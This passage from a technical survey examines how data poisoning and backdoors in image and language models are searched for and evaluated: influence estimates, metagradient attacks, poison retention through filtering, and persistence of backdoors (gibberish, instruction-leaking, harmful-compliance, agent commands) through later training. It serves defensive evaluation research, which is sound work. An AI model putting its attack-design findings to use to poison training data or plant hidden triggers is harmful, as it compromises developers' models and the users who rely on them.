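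One possible reason is redundancy. If 1,000 examples teach a habit and 500 would be enough, removing any 400 of them changes nothing, even though each one supports the habit. Influence estimates add up the examples' effects as though each acted separately. Poison may have the opposite problem, since 100 consistent examples could do far more together than the sum of their separate effects.

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more modest test of whether the examples with the highest estimated influence are relevant. They trained pairs of GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair trained on the whole corpus, and the other trained on the corpus without any sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or supported a certain fact. This let them verify that the removed sentences had taught the model that construction or fact. They then checked whether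 influence estimates for the full model ranked those sentences highly. On average, the highest-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact itself, and the results varied with the property tested, the model size and the method.

They also rescaled every gradient to the same length, following an earlier study, because a few examples with huge gradients would otherwise have dominated the rankings. Rescaling is sensible for finding relevant text, but it discards the size of each example's effect, which is needed to find the most damaging poison.

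The estimates are also unstable. Panda and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then swapped the positions of two training images and kept the rest in order. One image's influence score was high when it came first and much lower when it came second. Scores from a single run may therefore rank candidates partly by their position in the training data. To correct for this, Panda's group propose comparing gradient dot products for batches with and without the example throughout a run. They report that this method reliably picked out poisoned examples that had shifted the opinions of Llama-3.1-8B. Recognising poison already in a dataset is easier, though, than predicting how much damage new poison would do.

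### Influence estimates as an attack objective

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses influence estimates as the objective of an attack. It extends the standard formula to estimate how the trained parameters would change if a training example changed from z to z + δ. The resulting prediction for f is linear in δ, which makes it easy to maximise within a limit on the size of δ. The search can therefore adjust the training data directly without retraining for each adjustment.

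Their main experiments used small image classifiers trained on 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They tried to make the classifier assign one chosen test image to one chosen class. For each attempt, they altered the 100 training images with the most suitable influence scores, about 0.2% of the data, and repeated the last of ten passes through the data. They did this for 200 test images and all ten classes, making 2,000 attempts. The probability of the chosen class rose every time. The share of attempts in which it was the classifier's top choice rose from 10% to 37%; it had to start at 10% because one of the ten classes is always the model's current answer. Random changes of the same size had much less effect, so the influence estimates were clearly informative here.

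The language results are much weaker. Rosser and colleagues trained a transformer with about 4.8 million parameters to encrypt text by shifting letters through the alphabet, then tried to make it use the wrong shift. In the case they illustrate, the attack helped the chosen wrong shift more than any other, but the model remained confident in the right one. They also altered the tokens' numerical representations rather than the tokens themselves, an advantage no real attacker has. In another experiment, they altered tokens in the training data of a small model trained on children's stories to try to make it favour one animal word over another. This changed some probabilities and flipped some predictions. They call the language experiments preliminary and say the method was best at amplifying what a model had already learned.

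Luo and colleagues conclude that Infusion has reliable effects only in vision, and that its effects on transformers and language models diminish further with longer training. That seems fair. Even the image result is limited, because retraining covers only the last pass, so the altered images come at the end of training and the model has little time to recover. The result is much weaker evidence about poison that is present from the start.

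### Metagradients

Influence formulas try to infer the effect of data from the finished model. A metagradient instead follows the effect through the training run that produced it. Engstrom and colleagues write training as a sequence of steps,

s₍t+1₎ = h₍t₎(s₍t₎, c)

where s₍t₎ is the state of training after t steps (the parameters and anything the optimiser remembers), h₍t₎ is one update, and c is the choice under study, such as the weight of an example or the pixels of an image. The choice may affect every step, and each effect then passes through all the later steps. By the chain rule, the total effect on the final measure Φ is

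dΦ/dc = Σ₍t₎ (∂Φ/∂s₍t₎) × (∂h₍t−1₎/∂c)

For example, suppose training starts at x = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. The first example has weight w and pulls x towards 10, with loss ½(x − 10)², so the first step takes x to 5w. The second example pulls x towards 0 and halves it, to 2.5w. If Φ is the final value of x, its metagradient with respect to w is 2.5, because the second step halves the first step's effect of 5. If the examples came in the opposite order, the metagradient would be 5. The calculation accounts for the order of the data, the learning rate and when training stops, and it doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum.

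The sum must be computed backwards, from the last step to the first, and each term requires the state of training at that step. Storing every state of a large model would take too much memory. REPLAY, devised by Engstrom and colleagues, stores a small number of states and recreates the others by rerunning stretches of training. The reruns reproduce the same states because the data order and every other source of randomness are fixed. If training has T steps and the researcher splits it repeatedly into k segments, REPLAY stores on the order of k logₖ T states and runs training 1 + logₖ T times. With 4,096 steps and k = 16, it stores roughly 48 states and does four runs' worth of training. Differentiating through each update adds further computation, since it requires a backward pass through a backward pass.

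An exact gradient can still be useless if tiny changes in the data have erratic effects on the final model. Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite values with standard training procedures for this reason, so they looked for procedures that behave more smoothly. To test a procedure, they trained one model on the original data, another on data shifted by a small step in a random direction, and a third on data shifted by two such steps in the same direction. They then checked whether the second step changed the parameters in the same directions as the first. Widening the network, rearranging some layers and scaling down the final output all made training smoother. Models trained with the smoothest procedures were nearly as accurate as the best models.

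They then ran the poisoning experiment described earlier, also on CIFAR-10, in which the attacker controlled 1,000 training images. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so the attacker had more than 3 million pixel values to set and could also change the labels. Testing the effect of each value by trial and error would take more than 3 million training runs, whereas a metagradient shows which way to change all of them at once.

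At every step of the search, Engstrom and colleagues trained a model from random initial parameters on a reshuffled training set containing the current poison. They calculated how the model's loss on a batch of validation images depended on each poisoned image, changed the poisoned images slightly in the direction that raised the loss, and clipped any out-of-range pixel values. Because the initial parameters and data order changed at each step, poison that worked for only one set of parameters or one order would not have kept its advantage.

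The resulting accuracy on the separate test images is 78%, lower than the 83% that a single-layer network reaches after training on clean data. Gradient Cancelling, the earlier attack that lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one point, first finds parameters for a bad model and then looks for poison that would make training settle there. It probably failed because it relies on a minimum that a real training run may never reach, whereas a metagradient is computed through the run itself. This comparison is the best evidence that gradients through training can find far more damaging poison than earlier objectives did, although it comes from one small image dataset and one family of networks.

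Text doesn't allow such small changes, so in a benign experiment with Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, Engstrom and colleagues treated the number of times each instruction example appeared in the data as a weight. They computed the metagradient for every weight, then added or removed copies accordingly. The model trained on the selected data scored 42.5% on MMLU, compared with 41.2% when trained on all the data, and 36.7% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 35.2%. Metagradients can therefore be informative for fine-tuning a language model, but this experiment used them to improve performance, and only by selecting among existing texts.

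### A reward for each generated text

Thrush and colleagues combined metagradients with reinforcement learning to produce new text. Their method, Dataset Policy Gradient, trains a generator, which in their experiments is a Llama 3.2 model that paraphrases Wikipedia articles. A second model, the target, trains on the paraphrases, and the researchers measure some property Φ of the result. Every text x₍i₎ has a weight w₍i₎ in the target's training loss. All the weights equal 1, so they have no effect on training, but they make it possible to compute

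τ₍i₎ = ∂Φ(A(w, D)) / ∂w₍i₎, at w = 1

This number approximates how much Φ would rise if text i had slightly more weight, and it serves as the generator's reward for writing that text. One training run thus gives a reward for each of 1,024 texts, whereas SEAL's method would give only one reward. The target then returns to its starting parameters, the generator is updated, and the cycle repeats.

It isn't obvious that this is the correct reward. The quantity that the researchers want to raise is the average of Φ over datasets that the generator might write:

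F(π) = average of Φ(A(D)) over D drawn from π

where π(x) is the probability that the generator writes text x. The method instead follows the gradient of a surrogate. It keeps the texts that the current generator, π₀, has already written, and represents any change in the generator by reweighting them:

F′(π) = average of Φ(A(w, D)) over D drawn from π₀, with w₍i₎ = π(x₍i₎)/π₀(x₍i₎)

If a revised generator would write some text 10% more often, F treats the text as appearing 10% more often in the data, while F′ keeps the data fixed and weights the text by 1.1. The gradient of F′ at π = π₀ is the average of Σ τ₍i₎ ∇log π(x₍i₎), the standard reinforcement learning update with τ₍i₎ as the reward for text i.

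The two functions differ because weighting a text is not quite the same as repeating it. Both raise its average contribution to the training gradient by a factor of 1.1. But repetition raises the average of the squared contribution by 1.1 as well, and weighting raises it by 1.1², or 1.21, so the training noise differs. Thrush and colleagues prove that the gap between the gradients of F and F′ is at most of order

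η^(1/4) B^(−1/2) + √(ηT)

where η is the target's learning rate, B the batch size and T the number of training steps. The approximation is therefore good when batches are large and the learning rate is small compared with 1/T. (In the proof, T appears to stand for the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, which would make the second term smaller.) The result is an order of magnitude with unknown constants, so it can't say how large the error is in a given experiment.

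The theorem also requires more than smoothness, the only condition given in the main text's summary. The proof assumes that the target trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), that its loss is convex, and that the gradient noise never vanishes in any direction. A language model's loss is not convex, and the successful experiments used Adam instead of SGD. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. The theorem explains why the method is reasonable, but the evidence that it works comes from the experiments.

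### Optimisers and training steps

In one experiment, the choice of optimiser determined whether the method worked. Thrush and colleagues wanted training on the paraphrases to change the weights in one corner of GPT-2's output layer so that the pattern of increases and decreases drew the number 67 in a 6-by-7-pixel grid. They succeeded when they computed metagradients through Adam but not through SGD, even though they tried up to 14 learning rates for SGD and didn't tune Adam.

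With a single SGD step, the metagradient is the dot product of the text's gradient and the gradient of Φ. Adam adds further terms. Suppose one parameter typically has gradients of 100 and another 0.01. The first dominates the dot product, but Adam moves both parameters by similar amounts, so an estimate that ignores Adam's rescaling gives the second far too little importance. Thrush and colleagues infer that influence estimates miss something essential when they ignore the optimiser. That is plausible, but a mismatch between optimisers can't be the whole explanation, because they usually tested the SGD-trained generators on targets that were also trained with SGD.

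SGD partly worked in another experiment, where Φ rewarded the target for predicting text in a particular language that the prompts never mentioned. The generator learned to write its paraphrases in the required language (German, Spanish, French or Italian) when the rewards were computed with Adam, but not with SGD. Thrush and colleagues then used Adam to train a fresh model on 10 million tokens from the generator trained with SGD rewards, and the model's perplexity on a Spanish test fell from 204 to 54. Text from the generator trained with Adam rewards brought it down to 31. The generator had apparently learned something useful from the SGD rewards that doesn't show in the language of its output.

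To study the effect of longer inner training, they computed metagradients through 1, 8 or 96 steps of the target's training, and always tested the finished generator by training GPT-2 for 96 steps. They updated the generator more times in the shorter versions, so that all three used the same number of texts. More inner steps generally gave steadier progress but were only weakly related to final performance. Only 96 steps with Adam reproduced the 67 perfectly. The first attempt narrowly failed, and the second succeeded with a different sample of articles. When the goal was to shrink the weights of GPT-2's output layer, the one-step version stopped improving early. One step can still be enough for some purposes, since all the language experiments used only one. A reward from a single step is least trustworthy when the target will train for much longer.

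None of these targets was lost performance, so the experiments don't measure how badly poison can damage a model. Besides the 67 and the smaller weights, Thrush and colleagues had a generator embed a scannable QR code in GPT-2's weights. That experiment took 98,304 paraphrases for each of 200 updates, and they ran it only once. They also taught a generator to output a particular 32-character identifier that appeared nowhere in its prompts. Their baseline, which scored whole datasets directly, never made the generator produce any part of that identifier more often. The results show impressive control over training data, which the researchers acknowledge an attacker might use for subtle poisoning.

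The experiments also lack a poison rate, because the target trained only on the generator's texts in each inner run. A data poisoning attacker might supply 1% of the training set, and the other 99%, which is clean, would keep pushing the model back towards good performance. The method could in principle include clean data in A, but it is an open question whether the per-text rewards would still be informative.

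### What the gradient methods require

An evaluator who uses metagradients must know the details of the training procedure, including the starting parameters, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the clean data. Influence estimates require less, but still need a trained model's parameters and a representative sample of its data. These requirements are no obstacle for developers who test their own models, but an outside attacker would have to guess or use a surrogate model. The attack may then do less damage, as the image poison did under a standard training procedure.

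Even a developer with full knowledge needs to retrain on the final candidates, because these methods give only local estimates, valid for small changes to the current data. In the earlier example of 200 sets of poison with five runs each, retraining only on the ten sets with the highest estimated damage would still cut the number of poisoned runs from 1,000 to 50. It would be wise to add a few sets chosen at random, as Luo and colleagues did with their selections, to check that the shortlisted sets do more damage than random ones.

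The measure of damage must also be differentiable, so a proxy signal is needed even when the search follows the whole of training. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. An attack success rate judged by a grader has the same problem. Researchers therefore use loss or log-probability instead. Luo and colleagues, for example, computed influence on the log-probability of abstentions but reported how often the models abstained.

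The substitution can be harmless, as it was in the image experiment, where raising the loss also lowered accuracy, but a higher loss doesn't always mean lower accuracy. Suppose a search raises the average loss on 500 two-option questions by 0.1. It could have lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.81 on every question, which changes no answers. It could also have lowered that probability from 0.55 to 0.45 on half the questions, which makes 250 right answers wrong. The gradient method's objective rises by almost the same amount in both cases.

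## Whether the poison is retained, in the data and in the model

Retraining takes a lot of compute even for a shortlist of candidates, so evaluators often start with a check that takes less, which is whether the poison is still present in the dataset or the model. Data retention is the share of the poison that remains in the dataset after filtering and deduplication (the removal of repeated text). Persistence is how much of the poison's effect on the model remains after later training. People call both "retention", but a poison can have high data retention and no persistence, or the reverse.

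Suppose an attacker contributes 100 science questions with wrong answers to a fine-tuning dataset, and the developer's filters remove 60 of them. A model trained on the other 40 scores 2 points below the matched clean model. After a further round of clean training, it scores 0.5 points below. Data retention is 40%, persistence is 25%, and the measured damage in the finished model is 0.5 points. If the answers had been right, the filters might have kept all 100 questions, for a data retention of 100% and no damage.

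Checking data retention takes little compute because it needs no training. The evaluator runs the filters over the poisoned data and counts how much of the poison remains. Measuring persistence requires a poisoned model, but following the effect through later training takes relatively little additional compute. When Hu and colleagues built their command-line agents, pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days on 16 GPUs, or about 1,700 GPU-hours. Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning together took about 100 GPU-hours.

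To define persistence more exactly, let E be the difference between the victim and the matched clean model on the measure of interest, such as attack success rate. Then

persistence = E after later training ÷ E before it

The clean model has to go through the later training too. The ratio leaves out the size of the effect, so an effect of only 0.1 points that persists completely gets the same ratio as a much larger one that does.

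### How much poison stays in the data

The most detailed estimate of data retention for a language model corpus comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They were interested in text that outsiders add to other people's web pages as public comments. Their analysis, HALFLIFE, estimates the probability that such text ends up in a pretraining corpus:

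P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

Each factor after the first is conditional on the ones before it. Graf and colleagues estimated all three by simulation on archived pages. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in the archived copies with their own text. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the substituted comments, and the filters kept 5.5% of the pages that still had a substituted comment after extraction. The product of the three factors is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

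Only the last two factors measure data retention. Their product is about 4%, so roughly 1 in 25 of the substituted comments would have reached the corpus. The 3.4% measures the opportunity for poisoning, which depends on how the web is built, not on what happens to the poison. An evaluator who inserts poison directly into a test corpus should leave that factor out.

The filters, which score whole pages on language and general quality, would have discarded most of these pages even without the poison. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, compared with 5.5% for the poisoned pages, and Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference significant. A low data retention figure is therefore weak evidence that filters detect poison.

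Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more documents than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. This comparison overstates the threat because it counts documents, and a substituted comment averages only 37.5 words. If a typical page had 750 words, the poison would be 5% of each affected page and 0.0065% of all the text, even if the attacker had reached every page that takes comments. The comparison also compares a share of crawled pages with a share of a finished corpus, which has fewer documents. The poison's effect depends on how much of it the model is trained on, so reports of data retention need to state whether they count documents or tokens.

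It also needs to state what has to survive. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues simulated this on several kinds of poison. In one kind, which paired a trigger with unsafe answers, the unsafe content survived rewriting in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. A backdoor has to connect the trigger with the behaviour, so at most 6.7% of the documents could still teach it, even though counting only the surviving content would put data retention at 70%. Claims that one company's products are better than another's, which need no trigger, survived in 65.3% of documents.

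Graf and colleagues found no automatically placed text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, because such advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. Text poison placed in them would therefore not reach a model trained on those pages, so no training run is needed to measure its effect.

All these figures come from the filters used for Dolma 3, and other developers' filters may give quite different results. The simulation also ignores any website protections against automated posting, so the 3.4% may be too high.

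### Shares and counts

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that a backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the poison rate, so even an accurate share can be the wrong quantity to measure. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They trained each configuration with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each count, for a total of 72 models.

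The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. To measure this, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

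This threshold makes it hard to infer from data retention whether a backdoor survives. If filters keep 40% of the poison, an attacker who contributed 250 documents is left with 100 and the backdoor fails, while an attacker who contributed 1,000 is left with 400 and the backdoor presumably works. General degradation probably behaves differently, since Halder's group found that perplexity rises smoothly with the poison rate. If the rise is proportional to the rate to the power 1.5, removing half the poison removes about 65% of the damage.

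The figure of 250 poisoned documents doesn't carry over to other attacks either. Graf and colleagues divide it by their inclusion probability and conclude that an attacker would have to try to poison between 100,000 and a million pages. This calculation combines the data retention of one poison with the effect of another. The inclusion probability is based on comments that were short questions and answers in ordinary English, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs with their own backdoor, which was meant to make an agent issue a command. None of the models issued the command after supervised fine-tuning or at any later stage.

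### What is left after later training

Graf and colleagues also tested what their poison does to a model. They mixed it directly into the pretraining data, so all of it was retained by design. The poison favoured one company over a competitor, and they repeated the experiment with three pairs of companies. They took held-out statements favouring the attacker's company, swapped the company names to make opposite statements, and counted how often the model assigned the attacker's version a higher probability. They then fine-tuned the models on clean instruction data and repeated the test.

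At a poison rate of 0.1% of tokens, the increases over the clean models, in percentage points, were:

| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | Persistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

After pretraining, the effect is about 20 percentage points at every model size. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, for example, the preference for the attacker's company rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning, most of the effect has disappeared from the two largest models, so an evaluation done only after pretraining would miss the difference that size makes.

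The exact percentages for those two models deserve little weight. The evaluation used 20 held-out pairs of statements for each pair of companies, so differences of a point or two could easily be chance. At 1.3 billion parameters, the effect left after fine-tuning was 2.3 points at a poison rate of 0.001%, 3.3 points at 0.01% and 2.6 points at 0.1%. If these small effects were mostly real, a hundredfold increase in poison should have made some difference. The effect before fine-tuning was smaller at the two lower rates, so persistence was 21% at 0.001% and 18% at 0.01%. The fall to under 15% in both large models therefore holds only at the highest rate.

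Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, got a more durable effect from the same kind of poison. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poison, then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They tried four attacks separately. One shifted the models' preferences between products and beliefs about facts. The other three were backdoors that made a model write gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with harmful requests.

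The shifted preferences and beliefs were still measurable after both stages of clean training, on questions held out from the poison. The preferences in the experiment by Graf and colleagues mostly didn't last, and it is hard to say why the results differ because the two groups used different poison texts and fine-tuning data. A persistence result applies to a poison combined with a particular course of later training, and the same poison could persist more or less under another developer's recipe.

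The gibberish backdoor was the most durable. After all the clean training, poisoned models still answered up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger with gibberish, and they were indistinguishable from clean models when the trigger was absent. A poison rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor was still clearly effective at 0.001%. When given a handcrafted extraction prompt, all but the smallest poisoned models also leaked private instructions more than clean models did.

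The backdoor for harmful requests failed, and Zhang and colleagues rule out safety training as the reason. Their models could not reliably produce the behaviour even before safety training, because it requires coherent answers to harmful requests and the models had not learned to give any. Some effect of the poisoning did persist, though not the one the attacker wanted. The trigger changed the finished models' behaviour, often making their answers degenerate into nonsense.

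Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has a measurable effect after the clean training. This shows that some of the effect remains, but not what fraction. They could not easily calculate the fraction because most of the attacks target conversations, and a freshly pretrained model cannot hold a conversation.

Souly and colleagues measured the decline more directly. They trained a partly trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters on poison that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they continued with clean data for at least 1,700 steps. They repeated this for three ways of distributing the poison among the training batches, and the success rate declined at a different speed in each. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A short check would therefore have ranked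 the two wrongly, and no single persistence figure could describe both. With only three cases, Souly and colleagues chose not to say what makes a backdoor last.

In another run, they added the poison near the end of pretraining, and the success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, a backdoor that loses 10 points between steps 10 and 100 loses another 10 between steps 100 and 1,000. If the decline were linear instead, the success rate would reach zero by step 1,000.

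Straight after poisoning, the model sometimes also switched language in response to strings that only resembled the trigger. Clean training removed this side effect much faster than it weakened the backdoor. The backdoor therefore became more precise, and harder to discover by accident, while most of it was still in place.

These experiments cover only clean pretraining. The same paper's discussion calls persistence through realistic safety training an open question, and an appendix reports that the pretraining attacks did not survive the post-training the researchers tried. The widely quoted 250 documents are enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in a pretrained model, but the experiments don't show that the same number would compromise a finished chatbot.

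### Poison in more than one stage

Persistence also depends on whether the later training is clean. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. They tested Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests, and they report the poison rate as a share of the refusals alone. Their 2% poison rate is therefore 90 examples, or 0.37% of the whole set.

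Those 90 examples produced an attack success rate above 90% immediately after fine-tuning. Sanderson and colleagues then applied clean preference training, either directly on the comparisons (direct preference optimisation, or DPO) or through a reward model and reinforcement learning (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO). Both methods reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

The result was very different when the preference data was poisoned too. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning only the refusals, up to 4% of them, gave a final success rate of 0%. Poisoning only the preference data, at 1.5% of pairs, gave 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100%. Sanderson and colleagues treat the last two as equal budgets, although the percentages are of different datasets. With PPO, neither poison had much effect alone, and the combination worked well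 in the larger models but not at all in the smallest.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it, which goes further than most of their evidence. In the two-stage experiments, the poisoned preference data came straight after the poisoned fine-tuning, while the backdoor was still fully active. These experiments show that a second round of poisoning can maintain a backdoor, but not that it can revive one that clean training has suppressed. A three-stage experiment with Llama comes closer to testing revival, because it included a clean round of DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO, and the backdoor did not return.

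Whoever is right about deactivation, a developer can't rely on a persistence of zero under clean training if they buy preference data from a source as hard to vet as the fine-tuning data. They would also need to test poisoned fine-tuning data and poisoned preference data together.

### Effects that appear late

An early test can overstate a poison's lasting effect, but it can also almost completely miss an effect that appears only after further training. Hu and colleagues saw such a delayed effect in one run with their 4-billion-parameter model, using a poison rate of 0.1% and a rare string as the trigger. The attack success rate was 0.2% after pretraining, 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 24.2% after preference training and 20.0% after reinforcement learning.

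These figures again count the best of 32 attempts. Per attempt, the success rate rose from 0.01% to 4.7% with fine-tuning. This run was the strongest of three with different seeds. Across the three, the average best-of-32 rate rose from 0.4% to 13.1%, and the weakest run reached 5.6%. The rate therefore rose in every run, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

The persistence ratio is misleading here. For the strongest run it would be 22.5 ÷ 0.2, or more than 100, which would mean that clean training multiplied the poison's effect over a hundredfold. More likely, pretraining had already planted the backdoor, but the test could not detect it until the model had learned the chat format. The first measurement therefore depended on the model's ability to handle the test as much as on the backdoor.

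An early check can also rank candidates in the wrong order. With the ordinary-looking trigger, average attack success rose from 8.0% after pretraining to 13.1% at the end of training for the 600-million-parameter models, and from 2.9% to 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter models. The 4-billion-parameter models ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% after pretraining, depending only on the seed, and from 83.8% to 97.7% after fine-tuning. An evaluator testing them right after pretraining would have dismissed at least one attack that later succeeded more than 80% of the time.

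In these experiments the backdoor became stronger with model size, whereas the preferences planted by Graf and colleagues lasted less well in larger models. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern with size, except that larger models were more likely to leak private instructions. A persistence result from a small model is therefore a poor basis for predicting even whether a larger one will retain more or less.

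Some behaviours cannot be usefully measured during pretraining. Souly and colleagues explain that a pretrained model will usually continue a harmful request with harmful text whether or not it has a backdoor, so the poisoned and clean models look alike until safety training teaches the clean one to refuse. They chose gibberish and language switching partly because both can be measured during pretraining. This is sensible, but it means the best evidence about how many documents an attack needs comes from behaviours that are unusually easy to detect early.

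The remedy is to train each model briefly on clean chat data before the test. In the 4-billion-parameter experiment, supervised fine-tuning took about 60 GPU-hours, less than 4% of what pretraining took.

### What a retention check can establish

Nearly all damage requires some of the poison to survive filtering. If the filters remove all of it, the developer trains on the clean data and gets the matched clean model. The exception is poison that causes a filter to discard clean text along with it, as can happen when a filter keeps or discards whole pages. The late-appearing backdoors show that poison can do damage without having an effect at an intermediate stage of training. An evaluator can therefore safely reject a candidate because none of it reaches the training data, but not because the model shows no effect halfway through.

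Neither condition is sufficient for damage. Data retention can be high without any damage, and rewarding a search for retention alone does not favor harmful text over harmless text. It makes more sense to use data retention as a pass-or-fail test before training, with a minimum number of retained documents or tokens, and then rank the candidates that pass by measured damage.

Retention checks are most useful after an attack has failed, because they help to show why:

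| Poison in the filtered data | Effect before later clean training | Effect in the finished model | Likely explanation | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not tested | Not tested | Data processing removed it | Advertisements in Graf and colleagues |
| Present | None | None | The model never learned the behaviour | Harmful requests in Zhang and colleagues |
| Present | Strong | Weak or none | Later training removed or suppressed it | Fine-tuning backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues |
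| Present | Weak or none | Strong | The early test came too soon | Agent commands in Hu and colleagues |

The first three explanations all lead to the same reported result, an attack success rate near zero, but a developer should respond to each differently. If the filters removed the poison, the experiment tested only the filters, not how the model would respond to poison that got through. If the model never learned the behaviour, it would be a mistake to credit safety training, and a more capable model or a higher poison rate might change the outcome. If later training removed the effect, the protection lasts only as long as the developer keeps that stage of training and keeps its data clean.

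## Loss, gradient and reward-model signals as stand-ins for success

A retention check can reject a candidate poison but can't rank the candidates that pass. Many searches rank them by a quantity from the training process, such as a loss, a gradient or the accuracy of a reward model. Computing these signals takes much less compute than measuring damage, but each signal depends on an assumption about what the rest of training will do.

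### Loss on the poison

The simplest signal is a trained model's average loss on the poison itself:

L_P(θ) = (1/|P|) Σ ℓ(z, θ), summed over the examples z in P

A low value means that the model has learned the poison. The search relies on the model behaving the same way on prompts outside P. That is a weak assumption, because large networks can memorise almost any training data. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), a paper on poisoning image classifiers, cites evidence for this.

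Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, trained two models with DPO and found that they learned the poisoned preferences almost perfectly but showed the intended behaviour far less often. In 10% of the preference pairs, the prompt concerned AI and the preferred response was negative about it. After training, Pythia-2.8B gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. On held-out prompts about AI, Pythia's negative responses rose from 1% to only 30%, and Qwen's rose from 1% to only 7%, even though Qwen had learned the poisoned preferences slightly better.

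Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because DPO works on the difference between two log-probabilities. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred (poisoned) response falls from −40 to −42 while that of the rejected response falls from −38 to −50. The difference moves from −2 to +8, so the model now prefers the poisoned response but is less likely to write it than before. Poor generalisation could also be responsible, since the preferences were measured on training pairs and the success rates on new prompts. Checking the preferences on held-out pairs would help separate the two explanations.

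To degrade a model's general performance, researchers have tried the opposite signal, a high loss on the clean data and poison together. Lu and colleagues tested this in 2022 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 3% poison. The attack lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.55 points, but a convolutional network's accuracy rose by 0.42 points. Their own attack, which maximised the loss on separate validation images, lowered accuracy by 2.79 points for logistic regression and 1.11 points for the convolutional network.

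### Similar internal features

A classifier's earlier layers turn an input into a list of numbers, its features, and the final layer scores those features. Feature similarity rewards poison p for having nearly the same features as a target input t, which means making ‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖ small, where φ stands for the earlier layers. If w is the vector of weights that the final layer uses for one class, then

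|w·φ(p) − w·φ(t)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖φ(p) − φ(t)‖

With ‖w‖ = 2 and a distance of 0.05, the two scores can differ by at most 0.1. A final layer trained to give the poison a certain label will therefore usually give the target the same label.

This argument holds only if φ stays fixed, as it does when a developer trains only a new final layer on top of an existing network. If training changes φ and the distance grows to 3, the scores can differ by 6 and the guarantee is useless. Geiping and colleagues report that attacks based on feature similarity become much less effective when the victim trains from scratch. Fine-tuning all the layers of a language model also changes its features, so a similarity measured beforehand may not last.

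### Agreement between gradients

Gradient matching scores the poison by the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

cos(∇L_adv(θ), ∇L_P(θ))

L_adv is the attacker's loss, which is low when the model shows the behaviour the attacker wants. A cosine of 1 means that a small training step on the poison moves the parameters in the direction that lowers L_adv fastest. The cosine is the one-step influence estimate divided by the lengths of both gradients, so it doesn't measure how large the effect would be. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) describes the underlying assumption that aligning the gradients is enough to make the trained model misclassify the target.

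To see when this holds, let G be the gradient of the loss on the whole training set, D ∪ P, and let K be a limit on the curvature of L_adv. One training step with learning rate η changes L_adv by at most

−η ‖∇L_adv‖ ‖G‖ cos(∇L_adv, G) + ½Kη²‖G‖²

If the cosine is positive and η is small enough, L_adv falls. Geiping and colleagues use a theorem of this kind to explain why their attack works. But the cosine here involves G, which includes the clean data, and the cosine must stay positive throughout training. Their search aligns only the poison's gradient, and only at the parameters of one clean model.

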